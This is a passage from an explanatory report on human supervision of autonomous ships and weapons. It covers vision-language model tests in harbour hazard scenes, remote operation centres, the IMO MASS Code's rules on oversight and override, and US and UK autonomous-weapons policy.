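The team tested the models on 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. The flags and people were real, but an image generator had added the fires and signs to real pictures. Another language model compared each description with an answer written by people and scored it from 0 to 1, with half the score for recognising the hazard. GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting scored 0.87 but took 59 seconds, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in less than 6 seconds. GPT-5's score was only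 0.04 higher, and the operator might have taken over before it answered.

Choosing a path was harder than describing the scene. At least 11 people rated the options for each scene. An option counted as acceptable if at least 60% of them accepted it, and up to three options could count as best. The table compares the best model, using the majority of three answers, with two fixed rules:

| Method | Acceptable choice | One of the best choices |
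|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model | 27 of 40 scenes | 19 of 40 |
| Always hold position | 18 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Always take the path farthest to starboard | 20 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

The model did better than either rule, but it still made an unacceptable choice in about a third of the scenes. The margins are also uncertain because there were so few scenes. The 95% confidence interval for the share of acceptable choices is 52% to 80% for the model and 35% to 65% for always going to starboard. Both rules are much simpler than the collision-avoidance software on a real autonomous ship, so the comparison does not show what the model would add to that software.

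In a simulation of the ten fire scenes, the model's choices took the boat an average of 3.5 metres farther from the fire after a minute. Keeping course brought it 4.3 metres closer, and holding position left the distance unchanged. The average gain was small, since a boat can travel 31 metres in a minute at 1 knot, but the gain in the best scene was 19.5 metres.

The models did worst on small, faint cues. Of the answers about diver's flags, 64% fell in the lowest quarter of all description scores, compared with 1% of those about fires. Both kinds of real hazard were harder for the models than either generated kind. Christensen and colleagues think this is mainly because flags and distant swimmers are hard to see, but acknowledge that edited pictures may be easier. The models date from 2025, and current ones would probably recognise more flags. A better model would still have only one camera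 and a choice of straight paths ahead, with no way to revise its choice.

The system also ran five times on a small research vessel in a harbour, with a diver's flag as the hazard. It worked from start to finish, and operators took control and docked the boat. The model needed about 30 seconds to answer, which is acceptable for a boat that starts from rest. A cargo ship at 12 knots would cover 185 metres in that time and could not simply hold position. A person raised the alert by hand in these runs, so they did not test whether software would notice the flag, which it must do before the model receives the picture.

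The proposal could still make supervising several ships safer, because a vessel that moves away from danger can wait longer for help. Nobody has tested that, since every run involved a single vessel.

### Who sits in the centres in 2026

Norway has the clearest example of one person ashore supervising three ships. According to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, the operating company Massterly got approval to run one vessel from shore in July 2025 and two per operator in October 2025. In February 2026 it began a trial with three per operator: the container ship *Yara Birkeland* and the cargo vessels *Marit* and *Therese*.

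The operator in the trial does the chief engineer's job from ashore and doesn't keep a look-out. Kongsberg Maritime, which supplies the technology, lists power management, ballast and deck machinery among the systems the engineer monitors and controls. The ships still have bridge crews to watch for traffic, so success with three engine rooms is little evidence that one operator could keep a look-out for three ships.

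The crews are shrinking, though. Kongsberg says *Yara Birkeland* started with five people, now has three, and will soon have two, when the technician moves ashore. It also says the centre can take control of the ship remotely if necessary. Krogness reported in July 2026 that *Marit* still had two people aboard while awaiting final approval to sail without a crew.

Other companies have published less:

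| Operation | Ships per operator | People on board | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massterly, Norway | Three, for engineering work | Bridge crews | Operator and supplier |
| Ocean Infinity, coastal surveillance in the Middle East | "Multiple" for a small team, with no number | Possibly none | Company executive |
| OMS Group, seabed surveys run from Singapore | Not stated | None | Company announcement |

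The Ocean Infinity entry comes from *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People* by Haagensen (2026), who runs the company's data services. Haagensen adds that a small team can oversee several vessels only if the data, procedures and decisions are designed for it. The company also plans a trial in Singapore's port waters (CNA, *MPA, Ocean Infinity to trial autonomous and remote marine operations in Singapore*, 2026). OMS employs certified master mariners to pilot its uncrewed vessels (MarineLink, *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore*, 2026). Rules on certificates and manning may limit each operator to fewer ships than attention alone would.

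Survey vessels are further ahead than cargo ships, but *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet* (Gilissen, 2026) describes their move from one operator per vessel to several vessels per operator as only beginning. Christensen and colleagues also describe most centres as having one operator per vessel. None of these companies has published how long its operators take to give a first command after an alert, how often two ships need help at once, or how many contacts its operators miss.

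Massterly's ships could provide some of this evidence while they still have crews aboard. An operator ashore could monitor the traffic around one, two or all three ships and report every contact that matters, without controlling anything, while the officers on board keep the real look-out. Comparing the operator's reports with what the officers saw would show what the operator missed with each number of ships, in clear weather and in fog.

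## What do the rules require of the people in charge?

A shipowner who wants an operator ashore to take over the officers' look-out needs approval from the ship's flag state, the country where it is registered. Since 1 July 2026, flag states have been able to assess such plans against the IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), which an IMO committee adopted in May. The Code is voluntary and mostly uses the word "should", but a ship has to comply with it to get a certificate under it.

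According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), the Code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. It applies to each autonomous or remotely operated function separately, even if a crew on board does everything else. A ship whose engineer works ashore could therefore fall under the Code even if officers still keep the look-out from the bridge, as they do on Massterly's three ships.

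### Classifying a contact counts as a control action

The Code defines a control action as "the acquisition of information, analysis of information, decision-making, or implementation of actions". These match the four stages of automation that Parasuraman and colleagues proposed in 2000. Software performs a control action when it detects a trawler, works out that the trawler is fishing, decides to turn or puts the rudder over. The provisions on control therefore cover monitoring as well as steering.

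The Code defines an agent as a human or software responsible for performing or supervising control actions. Equipment is autonomous if its developers have designed and verified it to determine control actions without human intervention under specified conditions.

Read literally, these definitions include equipment that has been on bridges for decades. An automatic radar plotting aid works out a contact's course without human intervention, which counts as analysis. The preamble is meant to exclude such equipment. It states that a ship becomes a MASS through autonomous or remote technology that augments or replaces the crew's work, and not through more automation alone. But a plotting aid also does work that officers once did by hand. In practice the flag state decides when the Code applies, because it applies only where that state considers other rules impracticable or insufficient.

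### The record of who does what

A certified ship carries a MASS Record, which includes a summary of how people and machines share its tasks. For each mode of operation, the owner has to identify:

- which functions are autonomous or remotely operated;
- which agent, human or software, performs each one;
- which agent supervises it, and how;
- whether each agent is on board or ashore;
- which other people and systems take part in the control action.

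The form has a separate table for each phase of the voyage. The summary also has to cover abnormal situations and emergencies, and it should let the flag state evaluate the operators' expected workload.

The next table is an invented example for a cargo ship with nobody on board. The ship's owner has divided the look-out into the four kinds of control action.

| Control action | Open sea: performed by | Open sea: supervised by | Harbour approach: performed by | Harbour approach: supervised by |
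|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the trawler | Software on board | Operator ashore | Software on board | Operator ashore |
| Classify it | Software on board | Operator ashore | Operator ashore | Master ashore |
| Choose a course | Software on board | Operator ashore | Operator ashore | Master ashore |
| Steer | Software on board | Second program on board | Software on board | Operator ashore |

The official form does not require this much detail. Each row covers a whole function, so an owner could enter "situational awareness" once, as software supervised by an operator ashore, without separating detection from classification.

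The form also has no column for the supervisor's authority. An operator who approves each class before the software applies it (level 5 on the ten-level scale) would get the same entry as one who learns of it afterwards (level 7). The entry would also be the same whether the operator watches continuously or waits for an alarm, although that difference can change the result of an RBAT assessment. Flag states have good reason to ask for these details, and they can do so because the owner has to describe how each function is supervised.

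### A human master and a duty to be ready

Under paragraph 8.7, on human oversight, the crew and remote operators responsible for a ship should be able to understand what its systems report, supervise them, verify their decisions as appropriate, and intervene or override them if required. They should have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situation awareness, assume responsibility and exercise control. They should also "always be able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions without risk to the outcome of the task.

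Software may supervise other software, as in the steering row of the table, but it cannot be the master. Every ship needs a human master with the means to intervene. The master may be ashore if no one is on the ship, but must be on board if anyone else is. Several people may take turns as master during a voyage, with only one responsible at a time. The Code does not limit how many ships with no one on board a person may be master of at once.

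### Alerts, watches and overrides

Under Chapter 13, each situation should produce only one alert, if practicable, with enough information for the operator to understand the consequences and choose a response. The system should raise an alert when equipment critical to the ship's operation exceeds the conditions it was designed for, or is about to. The GPS receiver on *Royal Majesty*, which chirped for one second and displayed its warning in tiny letters, would have fallen well short of this standard.

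These provisions do not help when the software misses a kayak or mislabels a trawler, because it may be working within its design conditions and have nothing to report.

Chapter 14 allows operators to keep a watch from ashore if their qualifications are at least equal to those in the STCW Convention, the international agreement on seafarers' training. The gamers in the Norwegian experiment would need these qualifications before a centre could hire them as operators, even though they did as well as the navigators. Under the chapter, watch duties should also maintain "operational attentiveness". This provision is the closest to the problem Mackworth studied, but it includes no method or measure.

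Flag states may count work in a remote centre as sea service when they renew an operator's certificate. An operator could therefore stay certified through years of watching software navigate. The chapter calls for training and drills in handling emergencies and system failures, but sets no minimum amount of navigation by hand.

Under chapter 16, a MASS has to follow the collision regulations, including the look-out required by Rule 5. Its navigation system should continuously monitor and analyse its surroundings, predict what will happen and make its analysis accessible. The chapter sets no detection distance, miss rate or false-alarm rate.

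Under the Code, the override should be simple to operate, be independent of the system it controls, and take effect immediately. Such a control could have helped the officers on *Manawanui*, although the Code does not apply to naval ships.

Under Chapter 18, which covers remote centres, operators should know the state of the data link, which systems they can control and where control currently lies. Two places should never be able to control the ship at once, and a transfer of control should never leave the ship without it.

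### Adding a second ship to a centre

The Code allows for centres that run several ships but does not specify how many ships each operator may handle. Operators' screens should sort alerts by ship, and an operator should be able to pass the alerts for some ships to a colleague. An abnormal situation that affects more than one ship should count as an alarm, which seems the right priority for a hazard such as fog along a whole coast. In an emergency, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over.

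An owner who changes the assumptions behind an approval should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. In the Code's example, the flag state may need to review the approval if the owner adds a second ship to a centre approved to control one. "May" is too weak, because operators in the Norwegian experiment performed worse with three vessels than with one.

DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary of the committee's decisions, notes that each ship's flag state must certify the centre. If a centre runs ships from three countries, all three must approve its plan for dividing the watches. They could reach different conclusions about the same operator's workload, since the Code sets no common figure.

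### Does the Code contradict itself?

In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) doubts that a completely autonomous function can exist under the Code. Friedman points out that the Code defines autonomy as working without human intervention but also requires human oversight and control. Paragraph 8.7.2 says that operating a ship without any human interaction "has limitations", but Friedman thinks this does not resolve the contradiction.

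One reply is that control can mean supervision. The definition of "autonomous" concerns who determines a control action, while paragraph 8.7.4 calls for "direct or supervisory control". Suppose software identifies the trawler and turns the ship while an operator ashore watches and agrees with the turn. The software has acted without human intervention, but the operator has still exercised supervisory control.

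This reply is consistent with the text of the Code. The Code excludes a ship that nobody is responsible for or can override, which corresponds to level 10 on the ten-level scale, but it allows software to act alone while a person supervises.

Friedman, who worked from a draft, also asks whether a remote centre could run without people and whether the manning rules require someone on board. The adopted text is fairly clear that the centre needs people but the ship may have none. It defines a remote operator as "a qualified person", and it allows the ship's manning document to assign posts to people on board or ashore.

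If human control mainly means supervision, safety in practice still depends on whether someone who has only watched for hours can take over.

### Can an operator always be ready?

None of the takeover experiments shows that operators are always ready to take control without risk. Experts think that taking control of a merchant ship takes minutes, and many participants in the experiments missed failures that set off no alarm. Much of this evidence comes from students, but it is strong enough that an owner who claims that operators are always ready should have to demonstrate it.

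"Ample time" is easier to apply because a designer can convert it into a detection distance, as in the example of the ore carrier and the life raft. If an operator ashore needs two minutes to take over and the ship needs five more to get clear, then at a closing speed of 12 knots the software has to raise the alert when the object is still 1.4 nautical miles away. If a kayak only becomes visible at half a mile, the ship would have to avoid it automatically or slow to about 4 knots.

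The Code also provides for a fallback state, a predefined condition that a ship enters when it can no longer stay within its operating limits. Slowing down or holding position could give the operator more time.

The ore carrier with an empty bridge is a harder case. An officer asleep in a cabin, ten minutes from taking over, is not "prepared" in any ordinary sense. The owner might argue that early detection still gives the officer plenty of time, or that an operator ashore is ready to take over instead. A flag state could reasonably accept the second argument and reject the first. The companies behind the project expect to use this Code, so its wording could determine whether the officer may sleep while the bridge is empty.

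Remote operators have to take part in realistic tests before a ship gets its certificate. The Code's list of topics for the test plan includes faults, unexpected inputs and fallback states, but not how quickly and how well operators take over. A flag state could fill this gap by making the software fail without an alert late in a quiet watch, then measuring how long the operator takes to give the first correct command.

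### From a voluntary code to a mandatory one

The IMO intends to learn from ships that use the voluntary Code. The IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) sets out the next steps:

- **December 2026:** A working group starts to develop the framework for an "experience-building phase".
- **2028:** Work begins on a mandatory code.
- **By 1 July 2030:** The IMO expects to adopt it.
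- **1 January 2032:** The mandatory code enters into force.

DNV describes 2032 as the earliest date and says the committee may have to revisit it. The IMO can adopt the mandatory code before the experience-building phase ends, so it might make the readiness requirement binding without evidence that operators can meet it.

The ships' own records could supply some of this evidence. The Code calls for logs detailed enough to reconstruct a ship's operation, including its automated decisions. If the logs include alerts and commands, they would show how long operators take to respond. Owners need to keep the data for only 30 days, though, so flag states would have to collect it regularly.

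### Human judgement over weapons

The Code excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service. Rules on autonomy in the armed forces come from national policies, and the best-known ones concern weapons. In the United States, the main text is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains the Pentagon's three categories. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An operator-supervised weapon can do the same, but a person watches and can intervene. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. By these definitions, Patriot's automatic mode looks operator-supervised,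 and the mode in which an operator orders each launch looks semi-autonomous.

The people who authorise and operate such weapons must follow the laws of war, safety rules and military doctrine. The weapons must all allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not require constant control. US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgement depends on where the weapon operates. This flexibility makes sense for a ship with less than a minute to stop a missile, but it also makes a breach hard to identify.

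The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons has never required a person to approve every shot. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor mentioned a "human in the loop". That version required senior officials to put a weapon through a demanding review unless it qualified for an exemption.

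The 2023 wording, including the definitions above, may be replaced. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and then a review every year. A week after the order, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risk that a rapid revision would shorten testing or reduce commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

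Congress has also enacted a provision on notification when the department waives the directive's requirements, which is recorded in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe a further proposal by Senator Mark Kelly to keep humans in authority over lethal force. If Congress enacted this proposal, it would be harder to change than a directive.

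Britain's standard is similarly flexible. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can meet this requirement by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting limits on its operation beforehand.

### How far weapons policies reach into sensing

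The American categories depend on who selects the target. A machine can detect, track and classify every contact, and the weapon is still semi-autonomous as long as an operator chooses what to engage. This is true even if the operator selects a friendly jet because the computer has labelled it a missile. The British wording mentions identification, but only for a weapon that also selects and attacks targets.

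Human judgement over firing is a limited safeguard against a wrong classification. The captains of *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* both decided to fire on aircraft they had misidentified. To address this, a policy would have to ensure that the person deciding whether to fire has separate evidence of what the contact is.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the definition of a weapon to the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. This would bring some earlier stages of automation under the directive. It would probably not cover a sonar classifier that only helps a crew search, although its wrong label could later reach someone with a weapon. The American and British definitions also do not call for a record of who classifies each contact and who checks the result, although the voluntary MASS Code does for cargo ships.
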